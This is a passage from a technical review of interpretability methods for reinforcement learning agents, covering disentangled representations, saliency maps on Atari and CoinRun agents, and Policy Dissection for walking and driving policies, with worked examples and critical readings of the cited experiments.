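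How long the edit lasts also matters. If the push lasts only one step, the displacement halves at every later step when $k = 0.5$ and stays at 0.2 when $k = 0$. A one-step patch can therefore have no detectable effect by the end of an episode, even though it changed the action as predicted.

### Which methods carry over

Switching channels on and off is the technique that transfers most directly to agents. A researcher can match a channel to the goal's position instead of to a table, set the channel to zero or a high value, and watch where the agent goes. Policy Dissection, a method for walking robots and simulated cars, uses a similar idea. But agents have no general replacement for the segmentation network, so the researcher has to decide which quantities to record from the environment and which measure of a rollout counts as the effect.

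In an agent, InterFaceGAN's procedure becomes a probe followed by steering. The arithmetic is the same, including the subtraction of one direction from another to keep two factors separate. But the subtraction guarantees separation only within a single time step, and only where the linear model holds. An edit that raises a walker's speed without changing the probe's reading for balance may still unbalance the walker a second later, because its body moves differently at higher speed.

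PCA runs on an agent's activations as easily as on $w$ vectors, but its ranking of components is less informative. A large variation in an early layer of a generator usually shows up in the picture, but in an agent it may reflect only a large variation in the observations that later layers don't use.

SeFa transfers worst to agents. An agent's first layer receives observations, so the eigenvectors of its weights identify the input patterns that excite that layer most, whether or not they matter for the action. Applying the same calculation to the last layer would find the directions that can change the action most, but the weights do not show whether any of these directions is dormant, like $h_3$ in the corridor example.

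Another option is to train the model to separate the factors. InfoGAN does this for image generators by rewarding them when certain inputs can be inferred from the image, and researchers have adapted the method to agents.

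## Agents trained to keep their factors separate

Researchers can train a network to keep its factors separate, instead of searching for them after training. The result depends on which kind of factor the training targets. Suppose a policy drives a car that has to overtake another. The other car's position is a factor of the environment and exists whether or not the policy represents it. The side on which the policy overtakes is a factor of behaviour, because it describes how rollouts differ. If changing an activation changes the side, that activation carries a factor the policy uses.

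### A code that the policy has to use

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, gave an image generator a second input, a code $c$, alongside the random vector $z$. An ordinary GAN is free to ignore $c$, since nothing in its training penalises drawing the same pictures for every code. InfoGAN therefore rewards mutual information between the code and the picture $x$,

$$I(c;x) = H(c) - H(c \mid x),$$

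where $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about the code and $H(c \mid x)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the picture is known. Calculating this exactly requires the true probability of each code given a picture, which is hard to compute. A second network $Q$ estimates it, which gives a lower bound:

$$L_I = \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid x)] + H(c) \le I(c;x)$$

With two equally likely codes, $L_I$ is 0 if $Q$ always gives each code a probability of one half. It is about 0.37 if $Q$ gives its guess a probability of 90% and is right 90% of the time, and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if $Q$ is always certain and right. Training adjusts both the generator and $Q$ to raise $L_I$, so the generator learns to draw pictures from which $Q$ can recover the code.

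On handwritten digits, the pictures' information about a ten-value code quickly reached its maximum of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Training used no labels, but matching each code value to a digit classified the digits with 5% error. As a control, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN with the same kind of $Q$ attached but no reward for information. Its pictures contained little information about the code.

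Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, applied this to policies that imitate human demonstrations. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, c)$, the probability of action $a$ given the observed state $s$ and a code that stays fixed for the whole rollout. A discriminator $D$ learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the human expert's, and the full objective is

$$\min_{\pi, Q}\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda_1 L_I - \lambda_2 H(\pi).$$

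The first two terms train the policy to act like the expert, $L_I$ trains it to make the code recoverable, and $H(\pi)$ rewards randomness in its actions. $Q$ takes single state-action pairs as input, because processing whole rollouts of camera images would take too much computation.

In a racing simulator, Li and colleagues recorded 80 human demonstrations for each of two manoeuvres, overtaking and turning. With a few exceptions, the value of the code came to determine whether the policy overtook on the left or the right, and whether it took a turn in the inside or the outside lane. Without $L_I$, the policy blended the two overtaking styles, passing on the right and then swinging suddenly to the left. $Q$ also sorted the human overtaking data into left and right with 81.9% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, a standard clustering method reached 55.4%, and a convolutional classifier, which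 needs labels, reached 90.8%.

*InfoRL* (Hayat, Singh and Namboodiri, 2019) replaced the demonstrations with a task reward. At each step, the policy receives the task reward plus a bonus for making the code easy for a second network to predict from the state and action. A continuous code came to control the direction of a four-legged robot and the speed of two simulated walkers. A code with two, three or four values determined which of several targets a robot arm reached.

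To get these results, Hayat and colleagues had to change the environments. The walkers' original reward increases with speed, so a policy that slowed down for some codes would lose reward. The new version gives the same reward for any forward movement above a threshold. The four-legged robot also gets the same reward for walking in any direction. A code can only control behavior that can vary without reducing the reward, unless the designers are willing to accept less reward.

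The bonus for recovering the code also doesn't require the behaviours to differ in an interesting way. A policy could twitch one joint slightly differently for each code, and $Q$ could recover the code from the twitch. Only the demonstrations, the reward and the network's tendencies steer training towards differences a person would want to name.

The designers draw the code at random, as with image latents, so any systematic difference in rollouts between codes is caused by the code. But they added the code as an input, and an ordinary walking policy may contain nothing comparable. Even for a policy trained this way, the results don't show which activations carry the code or how those activations affect the action.

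Li, Hayat and their colleagues also used only one code at a time, so their experiments show control over one factor but don't test whether two factors stay separate.

### Why observations are not enough

Nothing in the objective guarantees that two codes would stay separate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general result about this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They call a representation disentangled if changing one true factor changes only one entry in the representation.

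Suppose an object's horizontal and vertical positions, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Define

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The two new numbers are also independent and standard normal, but moving the object sideways changes both. A program that draws pictures from $(z_1, z_2)$ can be rewritten to draw from $(\hat z_1, \hat z_2)$ by undoing the rotation first. Both programs produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so a method can't use pictures alone to determine which pair is the right one.

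The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors whose joint density is a product. Infinitely many invertible functions mix every factor with every other and leave the distribution unchanged, even for distributions that a rotation would alter, such as the uniform. The result also applies to a policy with two codes, say for speed and heading. If we replace the codes with such a mixture, the policy produces the same rollouts equally often, so its expected reward is unchanged. Mutual information is also unchanged because the function is invertible. Only a restriction on $Q$ or on the policy network could favour the unmixed version.

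The proof assumes that the method is given only samples of the observations, and that any process could have generated them. Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. They then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. A researcher who trains one such model and finds neatly separated factors may therefore have been lucky.

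### Factors that actions can change one at a time

An agent has more to learn from than a collection of pictures, because it knows what it did between one observation and the next. Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, train a representation and a set of policies together, so that each policy changes one aspect of the representation. Let $h$ be the encoded state before a policy runs and $h'$ the one after. A vector $\phi$ stands for an intended change, and $\pi_\phi$ is the policy that tries to produce it. The training reward is

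$$S(h,\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{A(h',h,\phi)}{\mathbb{E}_{\varphi}[A(h',h,\varphi)]}\right],$$

where $A$ scores how well the actual change matches the intended one, and $\varphi$ runs over all the changes the agent could have attempted. They call this quantity selectivity, though it has nothing to do with the selectivity of a probe. With four equally likely changes, a policy whose result scores 1 for its own $\phi$ and almost 0 for the other three earns $\log(1/0.25) \approx 1.39$. If the result matches all four equally well, it earns 0. Like InfoGAN's objective, selectivity is a lower bound on mutual information, here between the intended change and the resulting state.

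In a small maze, the method found four changes, one for each direction of movement, and the agent's horizontal and vertical positions lay along perpendicular axes of $h$. Thomas and colleagues had added a duplicate "up" action and a diagonal one. The method treated both "up" actions as the same change and did not assign a separate change to the diagonal. In the maze, they also trained the encoder to reconstruct its input, which might have contributed to these results. In a second environment, with two digits that move separately on a grid, they dropped the reconstruction and still recovered all four coordinates almost linearly, though training took longer. They also report that training is unstable and often finds fewer changes than exist.

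### Action-Controllable Factorization

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, get a similar signal from recorded transitions, without training a policy for each factor. Their method, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), compares what happens after an action with what happens when the agent does nothing. In their example, a lamp has one switch for power and another for colour. Someone can tell which property the power switch controls by pressing only that switch and comparing the result with leaving the lamp alone.

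Let $T(x' \mid x, a)$ be the probability of seeing image $x'$ after taking action $a$ in image $x$, and let $a_0$ be the action of doing nothing. The images come from hidden factors $s_1, \dots, s_K$ through an unknown but invertible rendering process. ACF assumes that, given the current state, the factors' next values are independent, and that any factor an action doesn't affect evolves as it would under $a_0$. If $a$ affects only factor $j$, then

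$$\log\frac{T(x' \mid x,a)}{T(x' \mid x,a_0)} = \log\frac{T(s'_j \mid s,a)}{T(s'_j \mid s,a_0)}.$$

The terms for all other factors are the same in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, as does the effect of the rendering. The remaining expression depends on the next state only through $s'_j$.

Neither probability is known, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. ACF trains one classifier per action to distinguish transitions that followed that action from the rest, with a correction for how often the data contain each action. The classifier has to express its log-odds as a sum over the learned variables $z_i$:

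$$\sum_i \big[E(z'_i, a, z) - E(z'_i, a_0, z)\big]$$

Here $E$ is a learned score for how well a next value fits the action. If each $z_i$ matches one true factor, a single term of the sum is enough for each action. This rules out the rotated positions from the impossibility argument, where moving right by 1 changes $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ by 0.71 each and moving up changes them by 0.71 and −0.71, so both actions would need both terms.

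Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that each learned variable is an invertible function of exactly one true factor if only one term varies for each action and every factor has an action that affects it. In the proof, the gradient of the log-ratio has one non-zero entry in both the true and the learned coordinates, so the matrix of derivatives linking the two coordinate systems can have only one non-zero entry per row.

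The theorem assumes that the solution is sparse, but nothing in ACF's training explicitly penalises extra terms. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues only conjecture that competition between the classifiers removes them. The theorem also assumes that factors vary continuously, while most of their test environments place objects on a grid.

They tested ACF on small images from three environments with known factors. In Taxi, a taxi picks up a passenger. In FourRooms, the agent can turn and move through connected rooms, and in MiniGrid-DoorKey it needs a key to open a door. For each pair of learned variable and true factor, they trained a small network to predict the factor from the variable and recorded $R^2$, the share of the factor's variation that the prediction explains. They then matched each factor to a variable and averaged $R^2$ over the matched pairs (ideally 1). A second score averages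 the highest $R^2$ among the wrong pairs (ideally 0).

ACF separated the factors better overall than three earlier methods. Perfect scores are impossible in Taxi because the passenger moves only when the taxi does, so their positions are related. In FourRooms, an action's effect depends on which way the agent is facing, which caused trouble for a method that assumes each action always affects the same factors.

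In DoorKey, the hardest environment, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues also trained versions of ACF with one part of the objective removed. The table gives means and standard deviations over five seeds.

| Version of ACF on DoorKey | Matched pairs (ideal 1) | Wrong pairs (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.565 ± 0.042 | 0.250 ± 0.021 |
| without the comparison with doing nothing | 0.508 ± 0.077 | 0.235 ± 0.035 |
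| without predicting the action from two states | 0.529 ± 0.027 | 0.192 ± 0.028 |
| without estimating how often the data contain each action | 0.463 ± 0.069 | 0.230 ± 0.054 |
| without predicting the next state | 0.199 ± 0.059 | 0.103 ± 0.034 |

With a score of 0.565, ACF falls well short of recovering the factors. Part of the shortfall comes from the door's position, which no action changes and which ACF did not isolate. The evidence for the central part of the objective, the comparison with doing nothing, is weak, although Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conclude that every part is important. Removing this comparison lowers the first score by 0.057, less than the spread between seeds, and slightly improves the second. This may be because predicting the action from two states compares the same scores $E$ across actions, and so supplies much of the same information.

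ACF targets factors of the environment, and these experiments tested only the representation, without training a policy on it. A policy can need factors the agent can't control, such as the door's position. Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022), in *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, keep controllable and uncontrollable factors in separate parts of the representation. One predictor uses the action to forecast the controllable part, and another forecasts the uncontrollable part without using the action. With four mazes, two controllable numbers represented the agent's position and one uncontrollable number represented which maze it was in. Forecasting the next position requires all three numbers, because a wall may block the move.

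### Using a few comparisons as labels

Simple labels can also get around the impossibility result. *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) uses labels that compare two images, such as which one shows the door open wider. Comparisons of horizontal position are enough to reject the rotated coordinates, because an object at $(1, 0)$ is further right than one at $(0, 3)$ but has a smaller $\hat z_1$.

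The method first trains an encoder $e$ on comparisons among only 256 or 512 simulated images of a robot arm. A person chooses which factors matter, and the agent then practises reaching random values $z_g$ of those factors, with reward

$$r = -\lVert e(s') - z_g \rVert^2.$$

With this reward, the policy learns to put the object wherever $z_g$ specifies, so a factor of the environment becomes a factor of behaviour. After training, changing one entry of $z_g$ moved the object's final position horizontally, and changing the other moved it vertically. The final positions also correlated more strongly with the requested values than with SkewFit, a method that uses no labels, even when the comparison used SkewFit's best-matching entries.

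SkewFit learned more slowly even when it was also trained to predict each factor's exact value, which is more information than the comparisons contain. The benefit seems to come largely from choosing practice goals in the separated space, since using that space only to measure distance to the goal helped slightly at best. The person still has to know in advance which factors matter.

### Measuring separation without known factors

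Most robots have no list of true factors to compare with. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) build a substitute from the policy's own rollouts. For each neuron in a small network, they train a decision tree to predict the neuron's activity from physical quantities such as joint angles. Every path through the tree is a rule, such as "angle below 0 and angular velocity above 1", and the rules from all the neurons serve as the factors.

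Three measures then describe how closely individual neurons correspond to individual rules. The first is how much a neuron's activity varies while one rule applies. The second, the mutual information gap, is the difference in mutual information between the two neurons most informative about a rule, divided by the rule's entropy. If the entropy is 0.69 and the two neurons have mutual information of 0.5 and 0.2 with the rule, the gap is $(0.5-0.2)/0.69 \approx 0.43$. The third, modularity, is high when each neuron is informative about only one rule. The last two measures correct for rules that tend to apply together.

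Wang and colleagues compared six architectures on balancing a pendulum, making a simulated two-legged cheetah run, and driving from camera images. Neural circuit policies, a compact design in which activity evolves in continuous time, had the largest information gap in driving, 0.390 compared with 0.195 for the next best. Their lead on the cheetah task was small, 0.216 to 0.188. One neuron in the cheetah's network followed the phases of the gait, and another peaked when the body was about to trip or flip forward.

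Networks with a larger gap also tended to have shorter explanations, with rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.77 in driving. This is weaker support than it looks, because the comparison covers only six architectures and because explanation length and the gap are both computed from the same decision trees. Wang and colleagues chose the length measures because an earlier study had linked them to how quickly people understand an explanation.

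All three measures describe only what a neuron responds to, so a neuron could score perfectly without affecting the agent's actions, like the wall-colour unit in the corridor example.

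## Atari and CoinRun agents: maps of what the agent looks at

Most game-playing agents learn from reward alone, and nothing in their training encourages them to represent factors separately. In the late 2010s, researchers often explained such agents with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that affect the network's output. Researchers make these maps by editing the input or following gradients back to it, so the maps do not show where in the network's activations a factor is represented. Researchers still cited them as evidence of what an agent had learned to represent.

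### Blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how far the output moved. Their networks had two outputs. The actor gives each action a score, called a logit, which a further step converts into a probability. The critic estimates the value $V$, the total reward still to come. If $I$ is the current frame and $I'_{ij}$ is the same frame blurred around pixel $(i,j)$, the two maps are

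$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac12 \lVert u(I) - u(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2, \qquad S_V(i,j) = \tfrac12 \big(V(I) - V(I'_{ij})\big)^2,$$

where $u$ is the vector of logits. Blurring removes detail without adding new edges, as a grey square would. The frames measured 80 by 80 pixels, and testing every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 blurred copies per frame.

Suppose two actions have logits $(2, 0)$. If blurring a patch changes them to $(1, 1)$, the saliency is 1 and the agent no longer prefers the first action. If blurring changes them to $(4, 2)$, the saliency is 4, but the action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the logits. A patch can therefore be highly salient without affecting the agent's choice. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes a similar ambiguity in agents that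 estimate a value for every action, because each value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is.

Greydanus and colleagues watched videos of the maps and inferred strategies from them. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted one alien shortly before the agent shot it, which they interpreted as aiming. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the critic's map highlighted the far left of the wall for 70 frames while the agent dug a tunnel there. They called this a "tunneling mode".

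Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent won over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. While the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves against a predictable opponent. But the map was made by blurring only the current frame, and the agent had a memory. The ball could have had low saliency because the agent's memory already held information about its path from earlier frames.

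"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" tested its method with a planted feature. Agents were trained to imitate an expert, with the expert's preferred action coded into a few pixels at the top of the screen. For control agents, those pixels were random. The two kinds of agent played indistinguishably, but their maps differed in all three games. Among 31 students who watched both kinds play Breakout, the share who picked the control agent as more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps. This shows that the maps can show where important information is on the screen, but it doesn't test the accounts of aiming and tunnelling.

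### The same map for different reasons

A map can correctly show that the output is sensitive to a region and still suggest the wrong reason. Suppose one critic adds 1 to the value when the brick wall has a gap at column 3, and another adds 1 when it has a gap at any column. On a frame with a gap at column 3, blurring the gap lowers both values by 1. Both maps show a saliency of ½ there, but only the second critic recognises tunnels in general. Moving the gap to column 7 reveals the difference, because the second critic's map highlights the gap in its new position and the first critic's map is blank.

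Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, ran tests of this kind on trained agents. They first collected 46 claims based on saliency maps from 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with a further experiment. Some would be hard to refute by any experiment, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every such claim in a fixed form:

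$$\text{concept } X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{agent has learned representation } R, \text{ resulting in behaviour } B$$

They then wrote three hypotheses in this form and tested them in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's internal state. Toybox draws the screen from the edited state, whereas a blur produces an image that the game would never show. For each hypothesis, they made maps by blurring, by masking whole objects, and by computing gradients.

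Experiments did not support the first hypothesis, that bricks are salient because the Breakout agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and aims the ball at it. If that were true, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways, but it weakened when they moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not mirror the saliency map either.

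The second hypothesis was that the agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, used the displayed score as a guide to its route. The score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it every few steps with a random number. All four edits changed the agent's reward over time, and the two that made the score jump around clearly damaged its play. The score's saliency hardly changed. For the object maps, the correlations between changes in reward and changes in saliency were weak, between 0.04 and 0.27. (The main text calls all but one of them insignificant, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four.) The map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, but changes in saliency did not separate the edits that damaged its play from those that mattered less.

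The third hypothesis was that enemies in Amidar become salient when they are close, because the agent has learned to avoid them. In blur maps from ordinary play, the correlations between distance and saliency ranged from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies, which gives the hypothesis some support. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, only one correlation was distinguishable from zero, at −0.13. The other four were based on fewer measurements, so they don't rule out a small effect.

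The predicted pattern did not appear for any of the three hypotheses, but only the score experiment measured how well the agent played. In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues did not check whether the agent still aimed at the tunnel after they moved it, and the agent could have done so even with a different map. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against inferring a strategy from a map than against the agent using that strategy. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means.

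### Blinding an agent to a hazard

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, looked for features inside the network and tested them by editing its weights. Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past enemies, lava and buzzsaws to collect a coin at the far right. Because the coin is always there, an agent can succeed by learning just to go right, a problem the maze-solving agent also illustrates. The only reward comes from the coin, so the agent's value function estimates the probability of completing the level, slightly discounted for delay.

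The network had no memory and five convolutional layers. Hilton and colleagues asked how much each activation in the third layer contributed to the value. Let $a$ be the layer's activations and $F$ the rest of the network up to the value output. The method, called integrated gradients, scales the activations up from zero and adds up their effect along the way:

$$\text{attribution} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

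The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The attributions always sum to $F(a) - F(0)$. If $F(a) = a_1 a_2$ and $a = (2, 3)$, each activation gets an attribution of 3, for a total of 6, which equals the output. Multiplying each activation by the gradient at the endpoint alone would give each an attribution of 6, for a total of 12, which is twice the output.

They collected the attributions from a few thousand frames into a matrix, with a row for every screen position in every frame and a column for each of the layer's 32 channels. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a matrix as the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries, so they stored positive and negative attributions in separate rows. The factorisation gave a few directions in channel space, which they named by looking at the image patches that activated each one most. Some directions responded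 to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left. Unlike PCA on activations, factorising attributions favours directions that affect the value.

Attributions can mislead when features are correlated. For example, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. A network that should raise the value by 2% there could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The second network would seem to treat walls as bad for the agent. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations like this explain why their buzzsaw feature sometimes had a positive attribution.

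The researchers blinded the agent to a feature by editing the next layer's weights to ablate the feature's direction at every screen position. Each direction lay almost entirely along one channel, so the edit was close to deleting that channel. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had collided with when it failed.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
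|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made fatal collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the other failures almost unchanged. The two edits also serve as controls for each other, since removing the enemy feature did not increase buzzsaw collisions. It did increase collisions with enemies moving right, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can turn around, so the agent may have ignored some of them while they were still moving left. Because the test uses whole levels, it measures the effect of each edit as the agent's actions change what it sees next.

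The last row shows the effect of complete blindness to buzzsaws. Making them invisible added 31.83 percentage points, and the edit added 12.39, or about 39% as much. Hilton and colleagues repeated the procedure and reached about 50% before other abilities suffered, so the feature drives part of the avoidance, but the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

### The diversity hypothesis

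Hilton and colleagues found readable features almost only in the third layer, which detects objects. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects in each game level, but it has few visual patterns and simple rules. They proposed that a network usually develops readable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. They reasoned that people can only interpret fairly general features, and that training doesn't push a network to learn general features if it can memorise its training levels.

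To test this, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers judged each agent's features without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table shows averages over the two agents, and the last column also averages the two researchers' judgements.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
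| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

All the agents completed over 99% of their training levels, so they differed in what they had learned rather than in how well they had mastered the training set. From 100 to 1,000 training levels, the agents generalised better without becoming easier to interpret, so generalisation and interpretability did not always rise together.

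The judgements were also noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess the number of training levels from how smoothly the value rose, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. The scoring rule also penalised features if the value depended on background objects, but an agent that has memorised its levels may use those objects to tell how far it has come. The measure of interpretability therefore partly measures generalisation, which makes the link between the two less surprising.

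Hilton and colleagues also report evidence against the diversity hypothesis, which they call "highly unproven". They tried to generate images that would strongly activate a given neuron, a method that works on networks trained on photographs, but got only clouds of colour for layers beyond the first. Training on randomly generated object images, which should have added visual diversity, did not help. They suggest that diversity may matter only if the task requires the agent to deal with it.

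In *Facts in Stats* (2025), a language model trained on low-diversity data still performed poorly after its last layer was retrained on diverse data, so the problem lay in the features feeding that layer. The result supports the link between diversity and generalisation, but the experiment did not measure whether people could interpret the features.

### Game agents in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still treats saliency maps as one of the main ways to explain single actions, and notes that most experiments with them use Atari games. Some newer studies combine the maps with the experiments that Atrey and colleagues called for. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the saliency of all pixels belonging to an object and track the totals during training. In Breakout,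 bricks received about 60% of the total saliency in agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. Recolouring the bricks removed nearly all the reward of the DQN and QR-DQN agents at some points in training, but had little effect on the A2C and PPO agents. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and a wall affected neither group.

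Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks. The maps therefore correctly indicated which agents would be vulnerable, but recolouring doesn't show what those agents use the bricks for.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) edited the game state directly, as Atrey and colleagues did, but didn't use maps. Their agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, in which collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They created four versions of each state, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% expected from random ranking. It also gave a higher value to a ripe plant, which the agent can eat for a reward, than to an unripe one in 99.31% of cases.

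Naderi and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the critic contains a model of the game's rules. A simpler explanation is that the critic has learned that a diamond and a pickaxe together usually precede a reward. Learning this doesn't require predicting what any action will do. The tests cover only the critic's estimates, not the actor's choices, and don't show where in the network the rule is represented.

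SAEs are an alternative to NMF for finding features inside game agents. DuPlessie applied them to a small agent trained on one simple task and found some readable features, but many that never activated. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a term to the usual training objective that rewards the SAE for keeping enough information to predict the agent's action scores. This favours features related to behaviour, but showing that they cause it still requires an edit like the one in CoinRun.

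Researchers also still have no known correct explanations of trained agents to check their own against. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that Greydanus and colleagues could verify their maps only where they had planted the feature themselves. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it, which lets researchers test explanation methods on a complex system whose workings they know completely. However, a method that explains the console correctly could still fail on a network that has learned to play its games.

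## Walking robots and simulated cars: single units that set speed and heading

Researchers studying a game-playing agent have to guess which objects on the screen matter to it, but a short list of measurements, such as speed, heading and body height, describes most of what a walking robot or simulated car does. The simulator can record these measurements at every step. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) used them to search for single units that control speed, heading and similar quantities. Their method, Policy Dissection, takes a trained policy and matches each measurement to one unit by comparing their rhythms, whereas GAN Dissection matched channels to objects by their position in the picture. A person can then press a key to overwrite the matched unit while the agent moves.

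### Matching a unit to a movement

The policies are multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The main driving policy has two hidden layers of 256 units each, which gives 512 candidate units. Li and colleagues run the policy for five episodes and record every unit's output and every measurement.

A unit may lead or lag behind the movement it controls, so comparing the two curves step by step could miss a match. The method compares their frequencies instead. A short-time Fourier transform cuts a recording $x$ into overlapping windows, here 64 steps long and 16 steps apart, and computes how strongly each frequency $\omega$ is present in the window centred on step $d$:

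$$F_x(d,\omega) = \sum_t x_t\, W(t-d)\, e^{-i\omega t}, \qquad S_x(d,\omega) = |F_x(d,\omega)|^2$$

The function $W$ fades out the window's edges. The spectrogram $S_x$ keeps the strength of each oscillation and discards its phase (its timing within the cycle). For a measurement $s$, the method picks the unit $z$ with the smallest average discrepancy $\lVert S_z - S_s \rVert_2$ over the five episodes.

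The phase then determines the sign. Li and colleagues take the frequency that is strongest in $s$, average the phase difference $p$ between unit and measurement at that frequency, and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{|2p|}{\pi}.$$

A unit that rises and falls with the measurement has $\rho = 1$, and one that moves in the opposite direction has $\rho = -1$. To increase the measurement, a person overwrites the unit with $v = c\rho$, where $c$ sets the strength. To decrease it, they overwrite the unit with $-v$.

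Take a single window of four steps with equal weights, and suppose speed varies around its average by 0.5, 0, −0.5 and 0.

| Recording | Values | Strength at 1 cycle per window | Strength at 2 cycles | Discrepancy | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| speed | 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0 | 1 | 0 | | |
| unit A | −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| unit B | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 4 | 4.1 | none |
| unit C | 0, 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
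| unit D | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| silent unit | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |

Unit A matches perfectly and moves opposite to speed, so with $c = 0.8$ a person would set it to −0.8 to speed up. Unit C matches equally well but lags by a quarter of a cycle. Its $\rho$ is 0, so the method can select it but then gives no value to set it to. Unit D follows speed exactly but at twice the size, and it gets a larger discrepancy than a unit that never changes because the published formula compares absolute sizes. For the same reason, measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second could change which unit is selected. The formula for $p$ also takes a plain average of angles, so two windows with differences of 170° and −170°, both nearly opposite, would average to 0° and give the wrong sign.

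Li and colleagues list the units for each behaviour in what they call a stimulation-evoked map. Braking in the car takes one unit. A robot's backflip takes three, matched to height, pitch and knee force, and may need a fourth to stop the robot from rolling sideways.

### A driver with two keys

For the driving test, Li and colleagues trained policies in the MetaDrive simulator on 50 maps with an average of two other cars each. They tested the policies on 20 new maps with an average of six cars, as well as traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five people with driving licences helped the policies under two conditions. In one, they took over the steering, throttle and brake during difficult situations. In the other, they pressed a key to overwrite the unit matched to speed when they wanted to brake, or the unit matched to distance from the side of the road when they wanted to change lanes.

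Success is the share of episodes in which the car reaches its destination. Cost is the number of collisions, and hitting another car or a cone does not end the episode. PPO and SAC are reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Driver | Success | Cost | Steps of human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
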